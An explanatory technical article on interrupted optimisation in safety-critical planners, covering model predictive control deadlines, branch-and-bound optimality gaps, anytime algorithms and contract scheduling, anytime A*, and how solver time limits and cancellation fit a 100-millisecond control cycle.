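# Interrupted optimisation in safety-critical planning: anytime algorithms, default fallbacks and honest reporting

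## Planners, solvers and deadlines

Interrupted optimisation occurs when a program has to give an answer before it has finished searching for the best available plan, usually because of a deadline. Self-driving vehicles, drones and electricity grids depend on programs that repeatedly plan and act on a fixed schedule, and a difficult calculation can take longer than the schedule allows. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what result the program will have when time runs out, when a machine can safely act on that result, and what takes over when it cannot.

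*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner of this kind, developed at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Ten times a second, the planner computes a path for the next three seconds. The vehicle follows the first tenth of a second of that path, and the planner then computes a new one from the vehicle's current position. This repeated optimisation over a short future horizon is known as model predictive control (MPC).

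The team ran the planner on a workstation through 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic. Half of the 28,131 calculations finished within about 28 milliseconds, inside the 100 milliseconds available. One in a hundred took more than a second, and the slowest took 5.74 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 80 metres. So the team repeated the scenes with a limit of 90 milliseconds of processor time per calculation. The limit cut off 11.9% of the calculations. The longest still lasted 104 milliseconds, because the program checks its clock only between steps.

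The results of the cut-off calculations varied enormously. The team examined 1,102 of them in a separate run. In 34%, the vehicle's next step matched the model of its motion exactly, and in at least half the error was under a millimetre. In the worst case, the plan put the vehicle 15.5 metres from where its own steering and acceleration commands would have taken it. To correct such errors, the team kept the commands and recomputed the position from the motion model, which guarantees that the movement is physically possible but not that it avoids other traffic.

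### What a solver searches for

Such a planner contains a solver, a program that searches for the best choice that meets a set of conditions, called constraints. The best choice is the one that makes the objective, a number such as cost or travel time, as small (or as large) as possible. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a cart that rolls towards a target with a wall ahead. The choice is a sequence of accelerations. The objective adds up penalties for distance from the target, speed and effort, while the constraints cap the acceleration and set a minimum clearance from the wall.

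Any sequence that meets every constraint is a feasible solution, even if it is slow and clumsy. The optimal solution is the feasible one with the best objective. Some problems have no feasible solution. For example, a cart moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain before the clearance limit, more computing time will not produce a feasible solution. When a solver returns no solution, it may have been too slow, or the problem may be impossible.

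Designers often soften some constraints so that the planner isn't left without a solution. A hard constraint must hold in every solution the planner accepts, while a soft constraint can be violated, with a penalty added to the objective. As Lee points out, this changes the meaning of "feasible" when the softened constraint concerns collisions. In the Torc planner, the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard, while collision avoidance and the edge of the road are soft, with the largest penalties. The solver relaxed its collision constraint on about 2.5% of steps. A solution can therefore count as feasible and still pass closer to another car than the designers intended.

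### Incumbents, bounds and the optimality gap

Many planning problems contain yes-or-no choices, such as whether to run a particular power station tonight. The standard method for these is branch and bound. The solver first allows fractional choices, so a station can be, say, 40% on. This relaxed problem is much quicker to solve. It allows every solution that the original does, so its lowest cost cannot exceed the true optimum and is therefore a lower bound. The solver then picks one of the fractional choices, splits the problem into one branch with the station on and another with it off, and repeats the process on each branch. A solution with no fractional choices is feasible for the original problem, and the best one found so far is called the incumbent. The solver discards any branch whose lower bound is above the incumbent's cost, because nothing in that branch can be an improvement.

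Suppose the incumbent costs 105 and three branches remain, with lower bounds of 100, 103 and 107. The solver discards the branch at 107. No solution in the other two can cost less than 100, so 100 is the proven bound for the whole problem. The optimality gap, the proven limit on how much worse the incumbent can be than the best possible solution, is

(105 − 100) / 105 ≈ 4.8% of the incumbent.

If the solver now splits the branch with a bound of 100 into two with bounds of 102 and 104, the proven bound rises to 102 and the gap falls to 2.9%, although the plan has not changed. Conventions for the percentage differ. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren divide by the cost of the true optimum, which they had computed. They would report 5% for a plan costing 105 if the optimum were 100.

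Early termination means stopping a solver before it meets its own test for being finished. Branch and bound stopped this way usually provides a feasible plan and a bound on how much more time could have improved it. Sioshansi and colleagues add in a footnote that the solver may run out of time before it finds any feasible solution. They judged this unusual in power station scheduling around 2007, but it happens regularly on harder problems.

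The Land-Doig competition is a yearly contest in honour of the two inventors of branch and bound (Zuse Institute Berlin [ZIB], 2026). Its 2026 edition tested methods for finding good feasible solutions fast. Programs had five minutes for each of 50 mixed-integer problems, which combine whole-number choices with continuous quantities. Tjusila, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *CHAP*, report that their winning program found a feasible solution to 47. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found solutions to 44 in its default mode, and NVIDIA's cuOpt to 43 in a mode that only looks for feasible solutions. None of the three programs found a feasible solution to two of the problems. The organisers presumably chose difficult problems, so these rates are weak evidence about performance on routine ones. Extra time did not always help. After eight hours, Gurobi and a second commercial solver, Xpress,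 still had no feasible solution to three of the problems, including one for which the winning program had found a feasible solution within five minutes.

The same results show that the gap is only an upper bound on the real loss, which can be anywhere from zero to the full gap. On one problem Gurobi stopped after five minutes with an incumbent of 10 and a bound of 7, a gap of 30%. The eight-hour runs proved that 10 was optimal, so Gurobi had already found an optimal plan but had not proved it. On another problem Gurobi stopped with an incumbent of 56 and a bound of 1, a gap of 98%. The optimum was 1, so the real loss was as large as the gap.

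An optimality gap also measures only the objective, so two plans with nearly equal totals can treat the individual parts of a system quite differently. Sioshansi and colleagues compared eleven schedules for 276 generating units in New England, all within 1.82% of the lowest possible cost. Under each schedule, between 109 and 141 of the units earned a different surplus than they would have under the optimal one.

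### Solvers whose unfinished answers break the rules

Problems with continuous quantities, such as steering angles and accelerations, usually go to another kind of solver, the iterative numerical method. It starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it by solving a simplified version of the problem around the current point. It has to improve the objective and reduce constraint violations at the same time. In many of these methods, the violations shrink towards zero only as the run converges, so the point reached halfway through may not be a usable plan.

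This explains the 15.5-metre jump. The solver in the Torc planner is an interior-point method, which keeps every intermediate point strictly inside simple limits, here those on acceleration, steering and speed. It does not guarantee that intermediate points satisfy the equations linking each predicted position to the one before it. A plan cut off early can therefore respect the steering limit but contain consecutive positions that the vehicle could not drive between.

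Yes-or-no problems can have this difficulty too. Before branch and bound became fast enough, grid operators scheduled power stations with Lagrangian relaxation, an iterative method that drops the constraints linking the stations, such as the need to meet total demand, and instead penalises violations, adjusting the penalties each round. The final schedule still violates some of the dropped constraints, as Sioshansi and colleagues explain, so a separate procedure has to make it feasible.

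### Why solving time is hard to predict

Designers cannot easily avoid the problem by choosing a deadline that the solver always meets, because typical running times are a poor guide to the slowest ones. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone whose controller has 20 milliseconds to produce each command. In one configuration, the median call took about 2 milliseconds and 25 iterations. The 99th percentile was 102 milliseconds and 4,000 iterations, the most that the settings allowed.

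Those rare late calls could make a flight fail. Three seconds into the flight, the team abruptly switched the drone to a target nearly three metres away. When every command arrived instantly, the drone completed the 20-second flight. When the team replayed the measured delays, discarding each late command and holding the previous one, 13 of the first 178 calls missed the deadline and the flight failed at 3.56 seconds.

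A faster processor would have helped less than one might expect. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, the median call took only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as on the desktop machine, but the slow calls did not follow this ratio. In one configuration, the 99th percentile was 39 milliseconds on the Pi and 100 milliseconds on the desktop. Dao and colleagues attribute this to tiny rounding differences between the two machines' software, which changed which calls reached the iteration limit.

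Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, explains part of this unpredictability. Scheduling problems with yes-or-no choices are in general NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Such a method would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved in late November 2026.

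The month before, in the last week of October, OpenAI announced a refutation of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem about making many logical conditions true together, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the refutation in *Computational Complexity* within days, and Anthropic's AI refuted the hypothesis independently. This does not yet help planners with deadlines. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than exhaustive search only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

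Hardness in this sense would not explain the drone's slow calls, because its controller solves a convex quadratic program, a class of problem for which efficient algorithms have existed for decades. Complexity theory describes how the worst case grows across all problems of a kind, so an engineer cannot use it alone to predict how long the next problem will take on a particular machine.

### Hard and soft deadlines

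A deadline is hard if a single late answer counts as a system failure, and soft if lateness does some harm but the system can tolerate it. This distinction is separate from the one between hard and soft constraints, so a planner can have soft constraints and a hard deadline. Measurements alone cannot show that a system meets a hard deadline, because the slowest case may not have come up yet. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that such a claim for their planner would require a mechanism in the computing platform to enforce the deadline and an analysis of the worst-case running time on that hardware.

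The solver also has to share each control period with other tasks. In Lee's budget for one cycle, the times for estimating the machine's state, solving the problem and transmitting the command must add up to less than the control period minus a safety margin. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports a solver that needed at most 2.8 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond period to steer a pivoting mount. The full cycle, including measurement and communication, overran in 100 of 12,588 cases, once taking 44 milliseconds. The paper therefore treats its rate of 100 cycles a second as a nominal schedule and makes no hard-real-time claim.

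How much a missed deadline matters depends on when it happens. The driving controller in *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) ran every 50 milliseconds and missed its deadline on 62 of 6,315 cycles in a hardware-in-the-loop test, where real control hardware drives a simulated car. The system held the previous command each time, and the car completed all ten learning laps. Dao and colleagues tested a drone configuration that missed 1.5% of its deadlines on the desktop and 1.6% on the Raspberry Pi. The desktop flight succeeded, but the Raspberry Pi flights failed because the late commands bunched together just after the change of target. A deadline that is soft in steady flight can be hard during a sharp manoeuvre, and an average miss rate does not show when the misses occurred.

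Designers therefore need to decide, before a deadline passes, what the machine should do, whom the system should alert and how it should label the result. The machine might act on the incumbent or switch to a default fallback, an action the designers chose beforehand. Anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted, are meant to make the first option possible. The system may need to alert a human operator who can take over part of the work, for instance in the control room of a grid whose dispatch program has stalled. Labels matter because a plan may lack a proof of optimality, violate a constraint or have steps missing, and any of these partial results can look exactly like a finished plan to whoever receives it.

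## Anytime algorithms and what they promise

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, usually a better one the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the idea in 1988, in research on planning problems where the time available for thinking varies. Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford University, was working on a parallel idea, later known as flexible computation, for medical software. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected that computer scientists judged algorithms almost entirely by how long they take to finish, as if an unfinished calculation were worthless. For example, a doctor whose patient is gasping for breath may prefer a rough probability now to a precise one in ten minutes.

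Some common methods are already anytime algorithms. Hill climbing, for example, starts from any solution and repeatedly makes small changes that improve it. Branch and bound is one too, but only once it has found a feasible solution.

### The usual requirements

Researchers usually want four properties from an anytime algorithm. The most basic is interruptibility, which means that the program has an answer ready whenever something stops it. (Cancelling a running program cleanly is a separate engineering problem, which the next section covers.)

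The quality of the answer should also be measurable. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, lists three measures that had proved useful: how certain the result is, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. A diagnostic program might become more certain of one disease, while a route planner might start with a list of districts and fill in the streets later.

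The quality of the answer should never fall as the program runs. Designers can often guarantee this by storing the best answer so far and replacing it only with a better one, but the program must then be able to compare answers as it runs. Without this step, more work can make the answer worse. For example, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates at each depth and drops the rest, sometimes returns a worse solution when it keeps more candidates (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023, *Triangle Search*).

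The last property is diminishing returns, meaning that the early seconds should improve the answer more than the later ones. Horvitz also wanted quality to change smoothly, so that losing a little time would lower it only a little, but he accepted that computers work in steps and settled for limiting the size of the jumps in quality. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, add that the answer should converge on the ideal one, given enough time. These are all design goals, and a program can be called "anytime" even if it fails to meet several of them.

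### Performance profiles

A performance profile describes how an algorithm's quality depends on its running time. Suppose that engineers test a route planner on 100 typical problems. They score each result by dividing the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the planner's route, so a perfect route scores 1. A problem for which the planner has no route yet scores 0. The results might look like this:

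| Running time (seconds) | Average quality | Gain in the last second | Problems with no route yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 1 |

The averages rise and the gains shrink, as expected from the definition. Engineers often keep only the average column, although the last column may matter more for safety.

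The quality of the output can also depend on the quality of the input. Zilberstein describes a simulated robot with two anytime parts: a vision program that marks each position as free or blocked, and a planner that finds a path through the resulting map. The planner therefore needs a separate curve for each level of vision quality, which Zilberstein calls a conditional performance profile. In this experiment, the planner found paths about 10% longer than the shortest one in roughly 30% of the time a standard search needed to finish.

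Profiles like these help designers divide a fixed amount of time between parts of a system. Suppose the qualities of two parts add up and follow the curves 1 − e^(−2t) and 1 − e^(−t), so the first improves faster. With three seconds in total, the best split gives the first part 1.23 seconds and the second 1.77. At that point, a little more time would add the same amount of quality to either part. The faster part gets less time because its gains shrink sooner. For larger systems, the general problem is NP-hard, so designers usually work out the split in advance, sometimes approximately.

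### Contract algorithms and the doubling construction

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two types of anytime algorithm in 1991. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped without warning and still give a usable answer. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and may have nothing usable until that time is up. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. With more time, the program can use a finer table and get a more accurate answer, but a half-filled table may provide no answer.

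Contract algorithms tend to be simpler to build, and guarantees about them are easier to prove. They also suit many control systems. For example, a vehicle planner that always has 100 milliseconds can use a slightly shorter contract, provided it actually gets that much processor time.

When nobody knows the deadline, Russell and Zilberstein propose running the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling its time on each run. The runs last 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. The program keeps the result of the longest run it has finished. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends, because all the work on that run is lost.

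| Contract length (seconds) | Time when it ends | Longest contract finished just before then | Elapsed time divided by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | no limit |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

If the interruption comes just before 15 seconds, the program has spent 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds on finished contracts and nearly 8 on one it has to throw away. Its best result comes from the 4-second contract. A program given the deadline in advance could have run one 15-second contract, which is 3.75 times as long.

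In general, the contract of length 2^k ends after 1 + 2 + ... + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 seconds. Just before then, the longest finished contract has length 2^(k−1). The ratio is

(2^(k+1) − 1) / 2^(k−1) = 4 − 1/2^(k−1),

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. Researchers call the worst-case ratio of a schedule its acceleration ratio, because a processor that many times faster would make up for not knowing the deadline.

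The factor of 4 refers to computing time. The loss in quality depends on the performance profile and can be much smaller. If a contract algorithm had the profile in the first table, a 4-second contract would produce an average quality of 0.86, and extra time could raise that to at most 1. The typical loss of time is also smaller than the worst case. If the interruption came at exactly 15 seconds, the 8-second contract would have just finished, and the ratio would be 1.875. Zilberstein reports one diagnostic system in which the interruptible version was slower by a factor of about 2.

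### Whether the factor of four can be improved

Doubling is the best of the schedules that multiply the contract length by a fixed number a each time. The worst-case ratio of such a schedule is a²/(a − 1), which equals 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling. Increasing the length by only 50% each time also gives 4.5, because the program spends too much time on short contracts.

Irregular schedules cannot do better either. López-Ortiz and colleagues credit the proof to Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing in 2003, and a short argument shows why it is true. Let S_i be the total time of the first i contracts, in order of increasing length. Just before contract i + 1 ends, the elapsed time is almost S_(i+1), and the longest finished contract has length S_i − S_(i−1). A schedule that guarantees a ratio of r must therefore satisfy

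S_(i+1) ≤ r(S_i − S_(i−1)).

Let q_i = S_(i+1)/S_i, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing both sides by S_i gives q_i ≤ r(1 − 1/q_(i−1)). If r is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than q_(i−1), because q² − rq + r is positive for every q. The growth factor therefore shrinks with every contract. It cannot level off above 1, so it eventually falls below 1, which is impossible because the total time cannot decrease. When r is exactly 4, a constant growth factor of 2 satisfies the inequality, which gives the doubling schedule.

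The proof assumes one processor, one problem and no information about the deadline. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the answer. For n problems on m identical processors, López-Ortiz and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio is

(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m).

The ratio is 4 for one problem on one processor, as before. It falls to about 2.6 with two processors and about 1.9 with four, and rises to 6.75 when two problems share one processor.

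A prediction of the interruption time can also help. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, stretch or shrink the whole schedule so that a long contract ends exactly at the predicted moment. If the prediction is 12 seconds, the contracts could last 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 seconds, which add up to 12. When the prediction is right, the program has finished a 6.4-second contract and the ratio is under 2. When it is badly wrong, the ratio is still at most 4, because the contracts double in length. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no schedule with a worst case of 4 can guarantee less than 2 for a correct prediction. Designers can get a lower ratio for correct predictions if they accept a higher worst case. For example, making each contract three times as long as the last gives 4.5 in the worst case and 1.5 when the prediction is right.

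A tiny error can remove the benefit. If the interruption comes at 11.9 seconds instead of 12, the 6.4-second contract is unfinished and the program has only the 3.2-second result, a ratio of 3.7. Angelopoulos and Kamali propose finishing early. If the long contract ends at 10.8 seconds, it can last only 5.76 seconds, but its result is available for any interruption from then on. The ratio for an accurate prediction is then about 2.1, slightly worse than before, but the schedule protects against a 10% error.

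A range of likely deadlines may be more realistic than a single prediction. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, assume the scheduler has a probability for each possible interruption time. They measure performance by the ratio of the average interruption time to the average length of the longest finished contract. For any correct distribution, some doubling schedule brings this ratio down to about 2.77 (4 ln 2), or arbitrarily close to it, while keeping the worst case at 4. For the least helpful distribution, no schedule with that worst case can do better. In that case performance also declines gradually as the distribution becomes less accurate, unlike the sudden loss at 11.9 seconds.

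Random choices might reduce the factor further, but most of the recent evidence concerns a related problem, online bidding. A bidder submits increasing bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays for all of them. Without predictions or randomness, this is equivalent to scheduling contracts, and the best worst-case ratio of total payment to threshold is again 4. Choosing the bids at random can lower the expected ratio to e, about 2.72. Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026), in *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, studied bidders who also have a prediction. They worked out the best trade-off between performance when the prediction is correct and performance in the worst case, except in a narrow range near e. By their formula, a bidder who accepts a worst-case expected ratio of 4 can pay about 1.2 times the threshold on average when the prediction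 is correct, compared with 2 times without randomness. Angelopoulos and Simon (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, extended their methods to predictions that change during the run, which would be useful for a machine whose estimate of its deadline improves as it approaches an obstacle.

These expected ratios are averages over the program's own random choices. An unlucky run of the strategy that averages 2.72 can reach 4.3 times the threshold, while simple doubling never exceeds 4 times. For a machine that has to survive every interruption, that guarantee may matter more than a lower average.

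### When more computing is worth the delay

Some systems can choose when to stop. They need a rule that weighs a better answer against the cost of waiting for it. Zilberstein's rule uses the value of computation, which is the expected gain from running a little longer minus the cost of that extra time:

value of computation = V(t + Δt) − V(t) − cost of waiting from t to t + Δt.

Here V(t) is the expected value of the answer after t seconds. The program continues while the result is positive.

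Suppose each 0.01 of quality for the route planner in the first table is worth one point, and each second of delay carries a penalty of 6 points. The planner should stop after four seconds, because the fourth second adds 8 points and the fifth adds only 5. Its net value is then 86 − 24 = 62 points, compared with 60 after three seconds and 61 after five. If the penalty is 20 points a second, the planner should stop after two seconds. At 50 points a second, the penalty exceeds even the 40 points that the first second adds, and the machine would do better to follow a ready-made rule instead of computing a route.

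Horvitz made the same argument with a patient in intensive care. The computer can use a slow method that eventually gives a precise probability of disease, or a cruder one that improves faster at the start. The slow method is better while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient shows signs of poor oxygenation, the value of an answer falls more steeply with time and the crude method becomes better. If blood pressure collapses, a stored default treatment rule may be better than either. Horvitz illustrated this with sketched curves and did not test it on patients, but the argument rests only on the assumption that delay can do more harm than added precision does good.

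Zilberstein proved that the rule is optimal when the program applies it at very short intervals, the expected value of the answer rises with diminishing returns, and the loss from delay never grows more slowly as time passes. The proof is that once running for another moment loses more value than it adds, every later moment will add no more and lose at least as much, so the program can never recover the loss.

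Without diminishing returns, the rule can stop the search too early. Suppose the current plan is worth 60 points, and three more seconds of search would produce one worth 90, with no improvement before then. If each second of delay loses 6 points, waiting would gain 30 points and lose 18. But a rule based only on the next second would stop the search, because that second brings no improvement and loses 6 points. Branch and bound often improves in jumps like this, and finding the first feasible solution is always a jump. A rule that also accounts for longer waits would avoid the mistake if the performance profile shows that such jumps are likely.

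The rule also depends on knowing the cost of delay. Horvitz proposed asking expert physicians to estimate it in advance. In a fast-changing situation such as motorway driving, the program has to keep updating its estimate, and the updates take time. Zilberstein showed that when the cost of delay and the performance profile are both known and fixed, monitoring the program is unnecessary. The designer can calculate the best running time beforehand and use a contract algorithm.

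### Anytime A*: a solution with a proven bound

The profiles so far describe average performance. Some anytime algorithms can also prove how good a particular answer is. The best-known examples in route planning are anytime versions of A*.

A* searches for the shortest path through a network, such as a road map. For each place n that it might explore next, it adds the distance travelled to get there, g(n), to an estimate of the remaining distance, h(n), and it explores the place with the lowest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* finds an optimal path. Straight-line distance works as an estimate on a road map because no road can be shorter. The search can take a long time because A* has to rule out every path that might be shorter.

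Weighted A* speeds this up by multiplying the estimate by a number w greater than 1, which favours places that seem close to the goal. The path it finds costs at most w times the optimum. This bound holds because, when the search selects the goal, some place n on an optimal path is still waiting, with g(n) + h(n) no greater than the optimal cost. Its weighted total, g(n) + w × h(n), is therefore no greater than w times the optimal cost. The search selected the goal before n, so the path to the goal cannot cost more than that.

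*Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2007) turned this into an anytime algorithm by letting the search continue after it finds a first path. As in branch and bound, the program keeps the lowest-cost path found so far as its incumbent. It discards any place whose lower bound, here the unweighted total f(n), is at least the incumbent's cost. When nothing is left to explore, the incumbent is optimal.

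The search can usually prove a tighter bound than w before it finishes. Suppose w is 2 and the first path costs 120. If the lowest unweighted total among the waiting places is 80, the optimum cannot be less than 80. The incumbent therefore costs at most 120/80 = 1.5 times the optimum, whereas the weight alone guarantees only a factor of 2. If the search later finds a path costing 100 and the lowest total rises to 90, the bound falls to about 1.11. *Evaluating Anytime Algorithms for Learning Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes this calculation for a different problem, finding the best network of statistical dependencies. Branch and bound compares the incumbent with a lower bound in the same way to calculate the optimality gap.

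Another version, Anytime Repairing A*, starts with a high weight and lowers it each time it finds a solution. Lemons and colleagues tested it with weights of 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, among other settings. These weights give a sequence of guarantees, from a path with at most five times the optimal cost to an optimal path.

All these bounds depend on the estimate never being too high. If a new tunnel makes a journey shorter than the planner's estimated minimum, the search may discard the best route and report a false bound. The bound also applies only to the costs in the map the program received. If a road closed an hour ago, a path with a bound of 1.0 can be impossible to drive.

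### Hard cases for the promise

An anytime algorithm has nothing to return until it finds its first solution, and the definition does not limit how long that takes. Contract schedules cannot avoid this gap. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule has a bounded acceleration ratio if the interruption can come arbitrarily early. The proofs of the factor of 4 therefore assume either that at least one contract has finished before the interruption, or that the schedule begins with an infinite series of ever-shorter contracts, which no real computer could run.

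Anytime algorithms also differ in how long they take to find a first solution. Lemons and colleagues compared several on standard puzzles, with a limit of five minutes. Their own method, triangle search, had the best average solution quality at nearly all times on a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles. In its basic setting, it did much worse on three versions of a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part. At least one version of Anytime Repairing A* had solved every problem there before triangle search had solved any. The researchers had expected trouble on problems with deep solutions and accurate estimates, because triangle search spends so much effort exploring alternatives near the start.

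Designers can remove the gap by giving the program a feasible plan before it starts searching, so that the search can only improve on it. The guarantee then comes from that initial plan, so someone has to make sure it is still feasible in the current situation.

Average quality can hide failures even after most problems have a solution. In the first table, the planner's average quality after four seconds is 0.86, yet five of the 100 problems have no route. A planner that always produced a route of quality 0.80 would have a lower average but might be much safer. Zilberstein's method can use the full distribution of quality at each time, which would reveal the difference. But a distribution measured on typical problems may be wrong in an emergency, when the planner faces an unusual problem and has less time to solve it. In the drone tests by Dao and colleagues, the late calls that caused crashes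 came just after an abrupt change of target.

An improvement in the objective can also make a plan less safe. For example, a delivery robot might have to stay at least 0.5 metres away from people and otherwise take the shortest route. After one second, its planner has a 60-metre route that keeps 1.5 metres away from everyone. After three seconds, it finds a 55-metre route that passes someone at 0.6 metres. Both routes are feasible, so the program correctly replaces the first with the shorter one. But an error of 0.2 metres in the person's position would make the new route break the safety limit, while the first route would still meet the limit with an error of nearly a metre. If the distance from people were a soft constraint, the planner could choose a route that broke the limit.

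The designer can make the minimum distance large enough to cover such errors and treat it as a hard constraint. Every incumbent then has an adequate margin, but the planner will have fewer feasible routes and may take longer to find one. Alternatively, the designer can reward extra distance in the objective, but must then decide how many metres of detour a metre of clearance is worth. Anytime versions of model predictive control, which a later section covers, need a separate proof that the system stays safe when the optimisation stops early.

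Finally, the world can change while the program improves its answer. The cart in the previous section was moving at 1 metre per second and needed 0.25 metres to stop. If 0.35 metres remain when planning begins, the cart must start braking within 0.1 seconds. A planner that finds a rough braking plan after 0.05 seconds and spends another 0.1 seconds making it smoother will finish too late for any plan to stop the cart in time. A performance profile measured on static test problems would still show plan quality rising during that extra 0.1 seconds.

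## Stopping the solver and checking what it leaves

An anytime algorithm needs a surrounding program to interrupt it. In each planning cycle, that program has to work out the real deadline, stop the solver, retrieve the best result and test it. It then accepts the result, repairs it, or discards it and uses the default fallback. The solver has to stop early enough to leave time for these steps.

### A budget for a 100-millisecond cycle

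The real deadline is the moment when the motors, brakes or other actuators need their next command. Designers work backwards from that moment. For a vehicle that plans ten times a second, the budget might look like this:

| Task | Time allowed (ms) | Latest finish (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and estimate the vehicle's state | 8 | 8 |
| Run the solver | 60 | 68 |
| Wait for the solver to stop | 14 | 82 |
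| Retrieve and test the result | 6 | 88 |
| Repair the result or switch to the fallback | 4 | 92 |
| Send the command | 3 | 95 |
| Margin | 5 | 100 |

The 14 milliseconds for stopping match the Torc planner's worst overrun of its 90-millisecond limit. That limit is too long for this cycle. A 60-millisecond limit fits but cuts off more calculations. When Hajieghrary and colleagues varied the limit on 40 of their scenes, the share of calculations that reached it rose from 12% at 120 milliseconds to 55% at 30 milliseconds.

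Delays can be longer than any seen in testing, so the program also needs a rule that it stops waiting and uses the fallback if the solver has not returned by 82 milliseconds. This works only if the fallback is ready beforehand and something other than the solver's own thread checks the time.

The margin covers delays elsewhere in the cycle, so designers have to measure the whole cycle to choose it, and it is easy to leave out a small part. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* notes that in the tests of the pivoting mount described earlier, the timer stopped before the program wrote its log, so the measured time left out logging.

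### Why a solver's time limit is not a deadline

The Torc planner uses IPOPT, an open-source solver with two time limits. One limits processor time, the time the processor spends running the solver, and the other limits elapsed time. If the operating system pauses the solver for 20 milliseconds to run another program, the pause does not count towards the processor-time limit, but the vehicle keeps moving. Hajieghrary and colleagues limited processor time. The two measures stayed close in their tests, which ran the solver on a single thread of a workstation, but they could diverge on a busy vehicle computer.

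Switching to clock time would not solve the problem. According to COIN-OR's *Ipopt Options*, the solver's official documentation, IPOPT tests both time limits only during its convergence check between iterations, so a slow iteration can overrun either one. This is one reason Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that their planner runs in hard real time.

APMonitor's *APM.MAX_TIME*, the documentation for another optimisation package, gives the same warning and recommends an operating-system-level supervising program to shut down late runs. A forced shutdown frees the processor but destroys whatever the solver held in memory, so the solver should copy each new incumbent to storage that survives the shutdown. It needs two storage areas, so that the complete old plan stays available in one while it writes the new plan to the other. With only one area, a shutdown during writing could leave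 a mixture of the two plans.

Stopping by the clock also makes failures harder to investigate, because the same run may stop at a different point the next time. FICO's commercial solver Xpress counts how often it has checked its time limit, so an engineer can tell it to stop a later run at the same check.

A limit on the number of iterations is often more predictable. Dao and colleagues reduced their drone controller's limit from 4,000 iterations to 100. On the Raspberry Pi, each call then took at most 8 of the 20 milliseconds available. All twelve simulated flights with realistic delays succeeded, whereas all twelve had failed with the higher limit. The controller used its fallback for 2.4% to 5.5% of commands, but it followed the target slightly more accurately than before, perhaps because it switched to the fallback sooner. The team tested only one manoeuvre, so this improvement may not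 be typical.

The iteration limit also needs a clear margin. At 400 iterations, one configuration still failed in two of three flights. In another, calls occasionally took 64 to 68 milliseconds, which the team attributes to the operating system. An iteration limit cannot prevent interruptions by the operating system because it only limits the solver's work.

### Cancelling a running planner

The software that delivers the stop request can add delay. Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) is a widely used framework for robot software. Its standard scheduler finishes each task before starting the next one on the same thread, so a long planning task can block the request to cancel it.

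*Anytime ROS 2* (Teper, Kuhse and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that arrives one time unit after planning starts. The scheduler checks for new tasks only between rounds, so it does not detect the request until time 6. It then runs two tasks with higher priority, including another long planning task, and finishes handling the request at time 13. If the planner's work is split into pieces of one time unit, the scheduler finishes handling the request at time 4, which reduces the delay from 12 units to 3.

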